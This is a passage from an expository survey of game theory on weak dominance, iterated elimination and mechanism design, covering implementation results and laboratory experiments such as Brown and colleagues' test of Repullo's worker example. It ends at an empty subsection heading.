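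In the house example, the resident's primary hypothesis is that the burglar stays away, and the secondary one is that the burglar tries the door. Locking the door yields 1 under both hypotheses, while leaving it unlocked yields 1 under the primary and 0 under the secondary. The two actions tie under the primary hypothesis, so the resident locks the door because it does better under the secondary one. The burglar's primary hypothesis is that the door is locked, and the secondary one is that it is unlocked. Staying away yields 1 under the primary and 0 under the secondary, while trying the door yields 0 and 1. The burglar stays away because it does better under the primary hypothesis, so the secondary one doesn't matter.

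The resident can now regard a rational burglar as infinitely more likely than an irrational one and still have a reason to lock up. Brandenburger and colleagues say that the resident "assumes" the burglar's rationality, which is weaker than being certain of it. Replacing knowledge with assumption at every level removes the contradiction, and both players in the key game now carry their keys too.

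Brandenburger and colleagues assume caution by requiring, as part of their definition of rationality, that a player rule nothing out. Their theory shows that cautious players can reason coherently about one another, but it gives a player with a single hypothesis no reason to consider a second.

It also leaves open how far the reasoning can go. Brandenburger and colleagues study models that contain every possible full-support lexicographic belief and in which similar types hold similar beliefs. In such a model, unless a player's own choice never matters to them, the players cannot both be rational, assume each other's rationality, assume that the other assumes it, and so on forever. Each further level of reasoning singles out a smaller event that must be infinitely more likely than what lies outside it. The player's list of hypotheses is finite, so they eventually reach the primary hypothesis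 and have no more likely one left. Any finite number of levels is possible, and m levels lead the players to the actions that survive m + 1 rounds of removing weakly dominated ones.

Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, take this result to suggest that unlimited repeated elimination requires players to have prior knowledge of one another, which makes it more demanding than repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions. A later paper, *Common assumption of rationality*, proves that the infinite chain is possible in some models that contain all the beliefs but drop the similarity condition, and that players then choose actions that survive repeated elimination of weakly dominated actions. Whether unlimited elimination can be justified this way therefore depends on technical features of the model that few players could be expected to have an opinion about.

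### Repeated elimination and the order of steps

If players avoid dominated actions and expect others to do so, it seems natural to delete those actions, look for newly dominated ones in the smaller game, and repeat. With strict dominance the order of deletion never affects the result. With weak dominance it can, as in a game from Hillas and Kohlberg:

| | Column player chooses L | Column player chooses R |
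|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses T** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row player chooses M** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player chooses B** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The row player always does best with T, which strictly dominates M and B. The column player gets 0 from either action if the row player chooses T. The answer depends on which hopeless row goes first:

- Delete B. Against T and M, L now weakly dominates R. Delete R, then M. The result is T and L, with payoffs 2 and 0.
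- Delete M. Against T and B, R now weakly dominates L. Delete L, then B. The result is T and R, with payoffs 1 and 0.
- Delete M and B together. The column player's actions tie, and both survive.

The lecture notes *Weak Dominance and Never Best Responses* attribute the problem to the fact that a weakly dominated action can stop being dominated when a deletion removes the only case in which the dominating action was better. A strictly dominated action stays dominated as the game shrinks. Here, deleting M removes the only case in which L beats R.

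Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that no single prediction can stay the same under every deletion, since it would have to be both L and R. Samuelson's circle has the same underlying conflict, because unlikely actions matter for breaking ties under admissibility, but repeated elimination then discards some of them as irrelevant. Kohlberg and Mertens avoid the contradiction by defining the solution of a game as a set of equilibria that must contain a solution of each reduced game. In this game the set includes both T with L and T with R.

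The order of deletion also matters in the second-price auction. Suppose bids are whole numbers and a fair lottery breaks ties. If we delete Carla's dominated bids first, only her bid of 10 survives. Dan then gets 0 from any bid below 10 and loses on average from any bid of 10 or more, so all his bids from 0 to 9 survive, and Carla may pay any of those amounts. If we delete Dan's dominated bids first, only his bid of 6 survives, and Carla pays 6 with any of her surviving bids.

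*Order independence for iterated weak dominance* (Marx and Swinkels, 1997) shows that the order of elimination doesn't matter if, whenever a player is indifferent between two of their own actions given what the others do, everyone else is indifferent too. Any two full eliminations then leave equivalent games, apart from duplicate actions and the names of actions. The key game meets this condition because when Ana carries a key, Ben's choice makes no difference to either of them. The auction violates it because Carla's losing bid sets the price Dan pays. The working paper of the same title adds that the condition holds for games with sequential moves whose payoffs contain no coincidental ties.

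For other games, Hillas and Kohlberg consider one extension of admissibility well motivated, which is to delete all weakly dominated actions once and then keep deleting only strictly dominated ones. Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg derived this procedure in 1990 from slight uncertainty about payoffs, and Tilman Börgers derived it in 1994 from rationality that is almost common knowledge. The order of the later steps does not affect the result. In the house example, the first round deletes the unlocked door, and trying the door is then strictly dominated. In the game with T, M and B, both L and R remain, and in the auction each bidder is left only with bidding their own value.

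## How mechanism designs rely on weak dominance

Mechanism designers mostly leave the debate over admissibility to game theorists and treat admissibility as an assumption about behaviour. They use this assumption in four ways, which require very different things of the participants.

| Approach | What the designer assumes | What the designer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Unique dominant report | Everyone plays their dominant action | A prediction that holds whatever participants believe about one another |
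| Undominated Nash implementation | Participants reach a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated action | Full implementation of almost any rule |
| Implementation in undominated strategies | Nobody uses a weakly dominated action | Guarantees that need neither equilibrium nor beliefs |
| Repeated elimination | Nobody uses a dominated action, everybody expects this, and so on for many rounds | A single predicted outcome for almost any rule |

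### Predicting the truthful report

The designer of a second-price auction predicts that everyone will bid their value, which is their only dominant action. Maskin and Sjöström observe that researchers who work with dominant strategies usually worry much less about multiple equilibria than others do. Bad equilibria like the one in which Dan outbids Carla arise only if somebody plays a dominated action. Secure implementation is a stricter standard that also requires every Nash equilibrium to give the desired outcome.

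Few rules are strategy-proof, however. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may rank the candidates in any strict order and at least three candidates can win, every strategy-proof voting rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms use payments to extend the second-price auction to other collective decisions. They make reporting truthfully a dominant action if each participant's payoff is their value for the decision minus what they pay. But the payments generally don't add up to zero, so someone outside the group has to cover a deficit or take a surplus.

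Requiring a mechanism to give everyone a dominant action can prevent beneficial trades. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) cites a theorem about trade between one seller and one buyer. If trade is voluntary and no money enters or leaves, only posted prices give both sides a dominant action. The designer fixes a price without consulting either side, and the buyer and seller trade if both accept it. At a price of 50, a seller who values the object at 10 and a buyer who values it at 40 do not trade, although any price between 10 and 40 would benefit them both.

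### Discarding equilibria in dominated actions

In undominated Nash implementation, the designer predicts a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated action. This approach is mainly useful for rules that are not strategy-proof. An example with two friends shows why Nash equilibrium alone is often not enough.

An organiser is choosing an outing for Eva and Finn. Eva always likes the cinema best, then the museum, then the beach. Finn likes the museum best, but his second choice is the beach on some days and the cinema on others. Eva and Finn both know his ranking today, but the organiser does not. The organiser wants to choose the museum if the cinema is Finn's last choice, and the cinema otherwise. The rankings come from an example in Chung and Ely (2002), *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*.

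No mechanism fully implements this rule in Nash equilibrium. Suppose some mechanism has an equilibrium that leads to the museum on a day when Finn ranks the cinema last. Neither friend can then get something they like better by switching messages alone. On a day when Finn ranks the beach last, Eva's ranking is the same and Finn still likes the museum best, so neither can gain by switching then either. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium on that day too, and they lead to the museum when the organiser wants the cinema.

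Eric Maskin turned this argument into a general condition called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a social choice function chooses z in one state, and in a second state nobody prefers any outcome to z that they did not already prefer to z in the first. A monotonic function must then choose z in the second state too. Maskin proved that any function that a mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium is monotonic. With at least three participants, monotonicity is also sufficient for full implementation if the function satisfies "no veto power", meaning it chooses any outcome that all participants but one rank first.

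Monotonicity is a severe restriction. Maskin and Sjöström note that if participants may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, and the social choice function chooses each of at least three outcomes in some state, then it is monotonic only if it is dictatorial.

Weak dominance offers a way around the restriction because a change in preferences can leave an equilibrium intact while making one of its messages weakly dominated. The organiser can use the following mechanism, in which Eva and Finn choose at the same time:

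| | Finn names the beach | Finn names the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| **Eva picks the museum** | Museum | Museum |
| **Eva leaves the choice to Finn** | Beach | Cinema |

Finn's unique dominant action is to name whichever of the two he prefers. When he prefers the beach, the only equilibrium is for him to name it and for Eva to pick the museum. When he prefers the cinema, there are two equilibria. In the one the organiser wants, Finn names the cinema and Eva leaves the choice to him. In the other, Finn names the beach, and Eva picks the museum to avoid it. Like the incumbent's threat of a price war, naming the beach gets Finn his favourite outcome, the museum, without his ever having to accept the beach. But naming the beach is weakly dominated when he prefers the cinema, so excluding weakly dominated actions leaves only the equilibrium that leads to the cinema.

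Palfrey and Srivastava (1991), in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies*, proved that if there are at least three participants and none is indifferent among all outcomes, every rule with no veto power can be implemented in undominated Nash equilibrium. The theorem also covers rules that accept several outcomes in the same state, including majority rule, plurality rule and the Pareto correspondence, which accepts an outcome unless another is better for some participants and worse for none. Monotonicity is no longer necessary. According to Maskin and Sjöström, little more is required than that the rule depend on participants' rankings of outcomes and not on the strength of their preferences.

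Mechanisms that rely on weak dominance can make odd demands on participants. Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava (1990), in *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms*, offer a simple example for economic settings. In the two-person version, which Maskin and Sjöström describe, each person can either report both people's preferences or name a pair of allocations. Someone who names allocations gets nothing, so doing so is weakly dominated. The other person then receives whichever of the two allocations is better according to the preferences they reported for themselves. People gain by reporting their own preferences truthfully only in this case, which Maskin and Sjöström call the design's most disturbing feature. People must avoid dominated messages themselves but choose their reports as if others might send them. Samuelson found a similar circularity in the game between the resident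 and the burglar.

The method can also fail when participants have small doubts about their own preferences. Suppose Finn is nearly sure he prefers the cinema to the beach, but the film might be one he would hate, and Eva might know whether it is. If Eva left the choice to him only when the film was bad, he would do better by naming the beach. However small his doubt, naming the beach is then no longer weakly dominated, so the equilibrium that leads to the museum is no longer excluded. Chung and Ely prove that every mechanism that implements a non-monotonic function has this weakness if preferences are strict. The problem is much less serious when participants are certain of their own preferences and unsure only of other people's, as bidders for a painting to hang at home might be.

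#### Participants who do not know one another's preferences

Eva knows Finn's ranking, but voters and bidders often know only their own. *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* (Palfrey and Srivastava, 1989) extends the approach to such cases and uses a majority vote to show why it is needed. Three voters choose between candidates A and B, and each prefers B with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The vote has a good equilibrium, in which everyone votes for their favourite, but again it also has one in which everyone always votes for B.

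A more elaborate mechanism cannot remove this equilibrium without also removing the good one. To remove it, the mechanism would have to give some A supporter a message that elects A when the other two act like B supporters. In the good equilibrium, the other two are both B supporters with probability 0.64, so this message would elect A at least 64 per cent of the time. The A supporter's intended strategy elects A only 36 per cent of the time, when at least one of the others also prefers A. The A supporter would therefore switch to the new message, and the good equilibrium would no longer be an equilibrium.

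Discarding equilibria in weakly dominated actions solves the problem. Palfrey and Srivastava call a rule incentive compatible if truth is a best response when everyone else is truthful, a condition that any implementable rule must meet. They prove that it is also sufficient for some mechanism to have the rule's outcome as its only undominated equilibrium outcome, if:

- there are at least three participants, each of whom cares only about the outcome and their own type,
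- each participant, whatever their type, considers every combination of the others' types possible,
- nobody is indifferent among all outcomes, and everybody has a best and a worst outcome, and
- any two types of the same participant rank some pair of outcomes differently.

The requirement that participants care only about their own type matters. Suppose that all three voters want the candidate whom most of their private signals favour, and that each signal favours B with probability 0.8. If everybody always reports a signal for B, B always wins. Even a voter whose own signal favours A is content with B, since B is the right choice with probability 0.64. Palfrey and Srivastava prove that no mechanism can implement the majority rule here, even if the designer discards equilibria in weakly dominated actions.

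### Accepting whatever undominated play produces

Implementation in undominated strategies, unlike undominated Nash implementation, does not rely on participants to find an equilibrium. For each combination of types, the designer specifies which outcomes are acceptable and requires every combination of actions that are undominated for those types to lead to one of them. Participants need to know only their own preferences.

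Without further restrictions, this approach is too permissive. Matthew Jackson showed in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992) that, under very weak conditions, every social choice function has a mechanism that implements it in this way. The construction uses a game in which every action is weakly dominated. Suppose that two people each name a whole number, and the one with the higher number wins 100. If they tie, neither wins anything. Naming 8 weakly dominates naming 7, naming 9 weakly dominates naming 8, and so on, so a person who never uses weakly dominated actions can't name any number. A designer can attach an endless sequence like this to the messages that lead to unwanted outcomes and conclude that nobody will send them.

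*Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms* (Sen, 2021) presents an extreme example, due to Jackson, in which the designer wants to give a participant whichever of two outcomes, A and B, that participant likes less. A participant who prefers A has an infinite sequence of messages that all yield A against the message the other person actually sends. Each yields A against more of the other person's possible messages than the one before it, and so weakly dominates it. The only undominated message yields B. The mechanism therefore relies on the participant giving up a certain A because each message that yields it is dominated by a slightly safer one, and it is hard to imagine anybody doing this.

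Jackson therefore proposed that designers use only bounded mechanisms, in which every weakly dominated message is dominated by some undominated message. Every finite mechanism is bounded. The restriction removes the ladders, and with them most of the gains. A social choice function that a bounded mechanism implements in undominated strategies must be strategy-proof, for the following reason:

1. Let r and t be two possible types of a participant, and let m be a message that is undominated for r.
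2. If m is also undominated for t, then t can send it. If not, boundedness guarantees that t has an undominated message that does at least as well as m whatever the others send.
3. In either case, t's undominated message leads to the outcome that the function prescribes for t. So t likes this outcome at least as much as the one prescribed for r, and never gains by imitating r.

A designer can still gain by accepting several outcomes for the same combination of types. Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*, proved that a bounded mechanism can implement the Pareto correspondence, settling a question Tilman Börgers raised in 1991. Sen gives an example from auctions in which the bidder with the highest value wins and pays either the second-price amount or their full value, and the designer accepts both prices. If values come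 from a finite list, a finite mechanism implements this rule. Its revenue is never lower than that of the second-price auction and is sometimes higher.

Börgers and Li improve on the posted price in a similar way. The designer sets a cap of 50 instead of a price. The seller may refuse to trade or name any price up to the cap, and the buyer then accepts or declines. The seller who values the object at 10 can now ask for 30 and sell to the buyer who values it at 40. If nobody uses a dominated action, every trade that would have happened at a posted price of 50 still happens. The seller has to guess the buyer's value and trust the buyer to accept a good price, but need not consider what the buyer thinks about the seller.

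However, the designer can't be sure that the seller will lower the price. In *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies*, Yamashita (2015) derives an upper bound on what any mechanism can guarantee when the designer assumes only that participants avoid weakly dominated actions. He shows that the designer can attain this bound in auctions and in bilateral trade under certain conditions on the prior. With private values, the best mechanisms are the familiar strategy-proof ones, a second-price auction and a posted price. This is consistent with the advantage of the price cap, because asking for the full 50 is undominated for the seller, so in the worst case the cap does no better than the posted price.

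Yamashita has a more surprising result for interdependent values, where a bidder's value depends partly on what the other bidders know, as with drilling rights. The second-price auction no longer gives bidders a dominant action in this setting, but it still guarantees the most revenue, again under conditions on the prior.

Finding the best mechanism is harder with undominated actions than with dominant ones, because designers cannot restrict their search to direct mechanisms. A message that nobody sends may be the only thing that keeps another message undominated, so deleting it can change what people do. Carroll (2014) proves in *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation* that even with two participants with two types each, some rules require arbitrarily many messages.

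### Eliminating dominated actions repeatedly

Designers can do more if they may also assume that participants expect one another to avoid dominated actions, and so on for many rounds. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, prove that with three or more players and complete information, finite mechanisms can then virtually implement any social choice function under very weak conditions, meaning that the desired outcome occurs with a probability as close to one as the designer likes. The title can mislead, because "iteratively undominated" refers only to the removal of strictly dominated actions, as Kunimoto and Serrano (2010) point out in a footnote.

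In a later paper, *Exact Implementation*, Abreu and Matsushima (1994) use small fines and repeated elimination of weakly dominated actions to obtain the desired outcome with certainty, again with three or more players and complete information. The order of elimination does not affect the result in their games, though it can in others.

A two-player game shows how the approach works. If both players choose red, each gets 480 points. If both choose blue, each gets 240, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Matching on either colour is an equilibrium, and the designer wants blue. Each player submits a sequence of eight choices, and each choice counts for one eighth of the original payoffs, so a match on red earns each player 60 points and a match on blue earns each 30. The player whose first red comes earlier in the sequence pays a fine of 90 points, and both pay it if their first reds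 are at the same position.

A player who starts with red is certain to pay the fine. Consider what happens if this player changes the first choice to blue:

- If the other player starts with red, the change costs 60 but saves the fine of 90.
- If the other player starts with blue, the change gains 30 and cannot add a fine.

Starting with red is therefore strictly dominated. Once both players know that neither will start with red, the same argument applies to the second choice, then to the third, and after eight rounds only the all-blue sequence is left. Nobody pays the fine. With T pieces the argument works whenever the fine exceeds 480/T, so a designer can make the fine as small as they like by dividing the game into enough pieces.

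Smaller fines require more pieces, and so more rounds of reasoning. Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, used this game with 100 pieces to object that players would give up on the reasoning and choose the obvious equilibrium, red. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, replied that such repeated reasoning is consistent with conventional decision theory, and that the known paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality don't apply when everyone moves at once. They also suggested that a designer could explain the mechanism to the players.

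Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested this disagreement. Ninety students played the game with a fine of 90, in separate sessions with 4, 8 and 12 pieces. Each student played 14 paid rounds against different opponents. Theory predicts only blue choices with 8 or 12 pieces but makes no unique prediction with 4. In the last seven rounds of the two longer versions, only about one sequence in thirty was entirely blue. With 4 pieces, 29 of the 30 sequences in the final round were entirely blue. In all three versions, students typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red, so adding pieces, which should have strengthened the mechanism, only lengthened the red part.

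In this game blue is worse for both players than red, so the designer was working against their common interest. Sefton and Yavaş therefore ran a second experiment, in which blue paid both players more but red was safer. Players chose all-blue sequences 43 per cent of the time with 4 pieces and 38 per cent with 12, but with 8 pieces none remained by the final round. The mechanism worked better than before, but far less well than the theory predicts.

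In *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) asked whether a sequential version would be easier to understand. They compared the original mechanism with the one in Glazer and Perry's *Virtual Implementation In Backwards Induction* (1994), where players take turns and the last player to choose the unwanted colour pays the fine. Both versions had ten pieces.

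| | Simultaneous version | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|
| Undominated strategies, all paid rounds | 95% | 98% (second movers) |
| Games with the predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Games with the predicted outcome, final round | 30% | 18% |

Nearly all players avoided dominated strategies, but few games reached the predicted outcome. In the first paid round, none of the 43 simultaneous games did. Players could take the first step of the reasoning but didn't carry out all ten rounds of it, or didn't trust their opponents to. They got further with practice.

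These experiments tested only strict dominance, where choosing a dominated action always leaves a player worse off. Under repeated elimination of weakly dominated actions, a player who is sure what the others will do may lose nothing by choosing an eliminated action. Maskin and Sjöström cite work by Antonio Cabrales and Giovanni Ponti, who found that players can end up in the wrong Nash equilibrium of such a mechanism if they adjust their behaviour gradually, but reach the right one if they always switch to a best response.

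## Repullo's example, in which truth-telling is not the only dominant strategy

A designer who assumes that people avoid weakly dominated actions can still fail if a lie is a dominant action. Repullo's *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information* (1985) gives a small example. An extra message can make the lie weakly dominated, but the equilibrium in which people lie survives. Brown, Park and Velez turned the example into the experiment with beginners and experts mentioned earlier, and measured how much weak dominance changes what people do.

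### Two workers and a staffer

Repullo's example has two people and four unnamed outcomes. In Brown and colleagues' version, the two people are workers who report being beginners or experts, and the principal is a staffer who does not know their types. These are one worker's payoffs:

| | Co-worker reports "beginner" | Co-worker reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| **Beginner reports "beginner"** | 2 | 4 |
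| **Beginner reports "expert"** | 2 | 4 |
| **Expert reports "expert"** | 2 | 4 |
| **Expert reports "beginner"** | 1 | 0 |

Telling the truth is strictly dominant for an expert, while both reports are dominant for a beginner. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, but a beginner has no reason to prefer telling the truth.

The staffer has a reason to care whether the reports are true, because the staffer earns 5 if both are correct, 3 if one is, and 1 if neither is. A beginner who claims to be an expert therefore lowers the staffer's payoff by 2. The same lie raises the co-worker's payoff by 2, because a truthful worker gets 4 when the other worker reports "expert" and only 2 when the other reports "beginner". The next table compares truthful reporting with the equilibrium in which everyone claims to be an expert.

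| Workers' types | Both report truthfully | Both claim to be experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two beginners | Workers 2 and 2, staffer 5 | Workers 4 and 4, staffer 1 |
| A beginner and an expert | Beginner 4, expert 2, staffer 5 | Workers 4 and 4, staffer 3 |
| Two experts | Workers 4 and 4, staffer 5 | Workers 4 and 4, staffer 5 |

Lying only moves money from the staffer to the workers, since the three payoffs in each row add up to the same total in both columns. If each type is equally likely, each worker's expected payoff rises from 3 under truthful reporting to 4 when everyone claims expertise, while the staffer's falls from 5 to 3.

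The refinements discussed earlier cannot help the staffer. A dominant action remains a best response however the other players tremble, and Velez and Brown note that every equilibrium in dominant actions is proper. Beginners can choose between their two reports in any way, including by coin toss, and the result is still an equilibrium. Velez and Brown also show that in this mechanism, no equilibrium that noisy players can approach gives the staffer the desired outcome when a beginner is present. Of all these equilibria, the workers do best in the one where they always claim expertise.

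Repullo's example is unusual among strategy-proof rules. Velez and Brown list several rules from market design in which no dominant lie changes the outcome, including median voting and a well-known method for assigning pupils to schools. Under this method, a pupil whom every school ranks first has several dominant reports, but all of them lead to the same assignment. Repullo's beginner, by contrast, can change the outcome for everyone else without being worse off.

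### Why other mechanisms have the same equilibrium

Brown and colleagues prove that, however the staffer collects the information, any mechanism that robustly implements the staffer's rule also robustly implements the workers' preferred outcome. A mechanism robustly implements a rule if one set of strategies produces the rule's outcomes and is an equilibrium under every prior. Each worker's message must then be a best response to the message each possible type of co-worker sends, because the prior might make that type certain.

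For any such mechanism, let B and E be the messages that beginners and experts send in the equilibrium the staffer wants.

1. Suppose that a beginner faces an expert, who sends E. In the staffer's equilibrium, B is a best response to E, and it gives the beginner 4.
2. If the beginner sends E instead, the mechanism receives E from both workers and chooses the outcome for two experts. This outcome is also worth 4 to a beginner, so E is a best response to E as well.
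3. For an expert, E is a best response to E, because that is what happens when two experts meet in the staffer's equilibrium.

If both workers send E whatever their types, neither can gain by switching. This does not depend on the prior, so both sending E is an equilibrium under every prior.

Repullo's own theorem covers a narrower class of mechanisms, those that implement a rule in dominant strategies, but it applies to any rule and any equilibrium. Suppose that an indirect mechanism gives each type a dominant message, and that the designer builds a direct mechanism in which reporting a type has the same effect as sending that type's dominant message. Take any equilibrium of the direct mechanism. If a person of type t reports r there, let the same person send r's dominant message in the indirect mechanism, which gives the same outcome. No message is better for type t than t's own dominant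 message. Sending that message has the same effect as reporting t in the direct mechanism, which would not have made the person better off than reporting r. The person therefore cannot gain by switching to another message, so every equilibrium outcome of the direct mechanism is also an equilibrium outcome of the indirect one, with complete or incomplete information.

An indirect mechanism can thus add equilibrium outcomes to those of the direct mechanism but can't remove any. Repullo concluded that designers should require every Nash equilibrium, or every equilibrium when types are private, to give the desired outcome, and that the only role of dominant strategies is to ensure that direct mechanisms suffice.

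Both proofs require the mechanism to reproduce the rule exactly. If the staffer could change the rule slightly, paying one cent to anyone who reports "beginner" would break the tie and make truth-telling strictly dominant for both types.

The proof for robust mechanisms also depends on the staffer not knowing the prior. Suppose the staffer knows that each worker is an expert with probability one half, independently of the other, and that small payments between the workers are possible. Each worker may add a challenge to their report. The challenger receives 10 cents from a co-worker who reports "expert" and pays 11 cents to one who reports "beginner". Against a truthful co-worker, a challenge loses half a cent on average, so truthful reporting without challenges is still an equilibrium, and no money changes hands. If everyone claims expertise, a challenge wins 10 cents for certain. But a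 beginner who expects a challenge does better to report "beginner" and receive 11 cents than to report "expert" and pay 10, so everyone claiming expertise is no longer an equilibrium. In the remaining equilibria, a beginner lies at most one time in 21. However, the payments must fit the prior. If 60 per cent of workers were experts, a challenge would make money on average even against truthful co-workers, and the truthful equilibrium without challenges would disappear.

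Whitmeyer gives general results of this kind for a designer who knows the prior. In one of his constructions, a single extra message strictly dominates every false report, and the truth strictly dominates the extra message once the false reports have been eliminated. He also proves that with private values, independent types and unrestricted payments, the designer can get arbitrarily close to the payoff from any equilibrium of any mechanism by using a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful.

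### A third message makes the lie weakly dominated

Repullo's example includes an indirect mechanism with three messages for each person. In the experiment the third message is to leave the question unanswered. The mechanism treats a blank answer as the opposite of the co-worker's report. If one worker reports "beginner" and the other leaves a blank, the outcome is the one for a beginner and an expert, and a blank next to a report of "expert" counts as "beginner". Two blanks count as two beginners. A worker's payoffs are now:

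| | Co-worker reports "beginner" | Co-worker reports "expert" | Co-worker leaves a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beginner reports "beginner"** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Beginner reports "expert"** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Beginner leaves a blank** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Expert reports "beginner"** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expert reports "expert"** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Expert leaves a blank** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Telling the truth is now the only dominant action for each type. For a beginner, it gives the same payoff as lying in the first two columns and 2 more in the third. An expert who leaves a blank does as well as one who tells the truth if the co-worker reports "beginner", and worse otherwise.

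If everyone plays their dominant action, the staffer gets the desired outcome, so the three-message mechanism fully implements the rule in dominant strategies, while the two-message one does not. But everyone claiming expertise is still an equilibrium, as the theorem implies. Nobody leaves a blank in this equilibrium, so a beginner who lies gets 4, as much as from any other message, and the lie is a best response even though it is weakly dominated. Nobody leaves a blank in the truthful equilibrium either, so beginners there are also indifferent between the truth and the lie.

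The third message therefore helps only if people avoid weakly dominated actions even when avoiding them makes no difference to their payoffs, as Palfrey and Srivastava assume. Repullo doubted that a designer could rely on this. He argued that if workers have a reason to settle on the lie in the two-message version, the same reason may lead them to the corresponding equilibrium in the three-message version. The workers do have such a reason, since the lie raises their joint payoff by up to 4 in both versions.

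### A small preference for honesty

A beginner might also tell the truth because they dislike lying. Beginners are indifferent between their two reports in the direct mechanism, so even a slight dislike would be enough. If an honest report raises a beginner's payoff by a small amount e, the truth yields 2 + e or 4 + e and the lie yields 2 or 4, so the truth becomes strictly dominant and the workers' equilibrium disappears.

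*Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) builds a general method on this observation. In its simplest mechanism, two people who both know the true state of the world each report it. Player 1's report alone determines the outcome. Player 2's report has no effect on player 2's material payoff, so a slight preference for honesty makes truth-telling strictly dominant for player 2. Player 1 pays a fine if the reports differ. Since player 2 will be truthful, player 1 should be truthful too if the fine is large enough.

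This takes only two rounds of eliminating strictly dominated actions, compared with eight or a hundred in the Abreu–Matsushima game, and nobody pays the fine in equilibrium. With such fines, the method can implement any social choice function under complete information, including those that are not Maskin monotonic. This works because people now care whether their report is honest, even when it does not change the outcome. The proofs of Repullo and of Brown and colleagues do not apply here because they assume that people care only about outcomes.

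The method needs a message that people regard as the truthful one, so Holden and colleagues define a preference for honesty relative to a particular set of messages. A beginner choosing between two buttons with neutral labels might not see either choice as a lie, even if the mechanism interprets one as "expert". They would have to lie knowingly to enter a false statement about their type. The wording of the messages, which is irrelevant in standard theory, could then determine which equilibrium people play.

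### The experiment

Brown and colleagues tested the two remedies, weak dominance and wording, separately. They ran four versions, with either two or three messages and either neutral or explicit labels. In the explicit versions, a beginner who wanted to pass as an expert had to enter a statement they knew was false. The payoffs were the same under both kinds of labels.

The experiment had 159 subjects, 106 workers and 53 staffers, in 14 sessions. Each worker played ten rounds and drew a new type in each, with both types equally likely. The researchers paid each subject $10 for taking part, plus one dollar per payoff unit for one round chosen at random. Subjects earned $13.61 on average for a session of about 40 minutes.

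Brown and colleagues expected little difference between the versions when both workers were experts, and found little. In those rounds, both workers reported "expert" between 90 and 100 per cent of the time in every version. The versions differed in how beginners behaved:

| | Two messages, neutral | Two messages, explicit | Three messages, neutral | Three messages, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
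| Sessions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Workers | 24 | 24 | 30 | 28 |
| Beginners' reports: truth | 20.2% | 65.2% | 26.5% | 51.1% |
| Beginners' reports: "expert" | 79.8% | 34.8% | 68.1% | 40.3% |
| Beginners' reports: blank | – | – | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Experts' reports: truth | 99.1% | 97.6% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Workers who reported "expert" in all ten rounds | 16 | 4 | 17 | 4 |

With two messages and neutral labels, four out of five beginners' reports were false. Brown and colleagues classify 60.8 per cent of cases in this version as the workers' equilibrium and 28.3 per cent as truthful reporting by both workers, with almost all of the truthful cases in rounds with two experts. The 60.8 per cent must exclude rounds in which two experts both reported truthfully, which fit either equilibrium, because workers overall reported "expert" nearly nine times out of ten. At that rate, both workers in a pair must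 have reported "expert" in more than three quarters of all rounds.

Sixteen of the 24 workers in this version reported "expert" in all ten rounds. A truthful worker would do this only if they drew the expert type every time, which has a chance of about one in a thousand. Most of these workers therefore consistently followed the workers' equilibrium.

#### The effect of dominance

Adding the third message while keeping the neutral labels reduced false claims by beginners from 79.8 to 68.1 per cent. The regression estimate is a fall of 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 8 (p ≈ 0.16), so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a fall of about 25 points. The estimated likelihood of the workers' equilibrium fell by 11 points and that of the truthful equilibrium rose by 8, but neither change is statistically significant. The data do rule out admissibility's prediction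 that all beginners tell the truth.

Weak dominance also made no visible difference with explicit labels. Beginners told the truth 65 per cent of the time with two messages and 51 per cent with three. Most of the difference went to blanks, and the rest to false claims. For a beginner, a blank always yields the same payoff as a false claim, so it is weakly dominated too.

Brown and colleagues do not attribute the weak effect to irrationality, because the dominated lie cost beginners very little. A beginner who lies loses money only if the co-worker leaves a blank, and workers did so in 2.7 per cent of their choices in the neutral version. The loss in that case is 4 − 2 = 2 dollars, so the expected cost of lying was

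(4 − 2) × 0.027 = 0.054 dollars,

or about 1.5 per cent of the average earnings of 3.69 dollars. In the explicit version workers left blanks 4.6 per cent of the time, which gives an expected cost of 9.2 cents, or 2.7 per cent of average earnings. Brown and colleagues point out that a weakly dominated action can be a perfectly rational choice as a best response in equilibrium, and that neither cost comes close to what workers gain by cooperating.

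In the laboratory, the lie was not quite a best response for a worker who cared only about money, because blanks were rare but did occur. When the co-worker answers the question, a beginner's lie raises the co-worker's payoff by 2 dollars. In the neutral version, this happened about 36 times as often as the case in which the liar loses 2 dollars. A beginner who valued a co-worker's dollar at 3 cents or more, and had no qualms about lying or about the staffer, would therefore still have lied.

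#### The effect of wording

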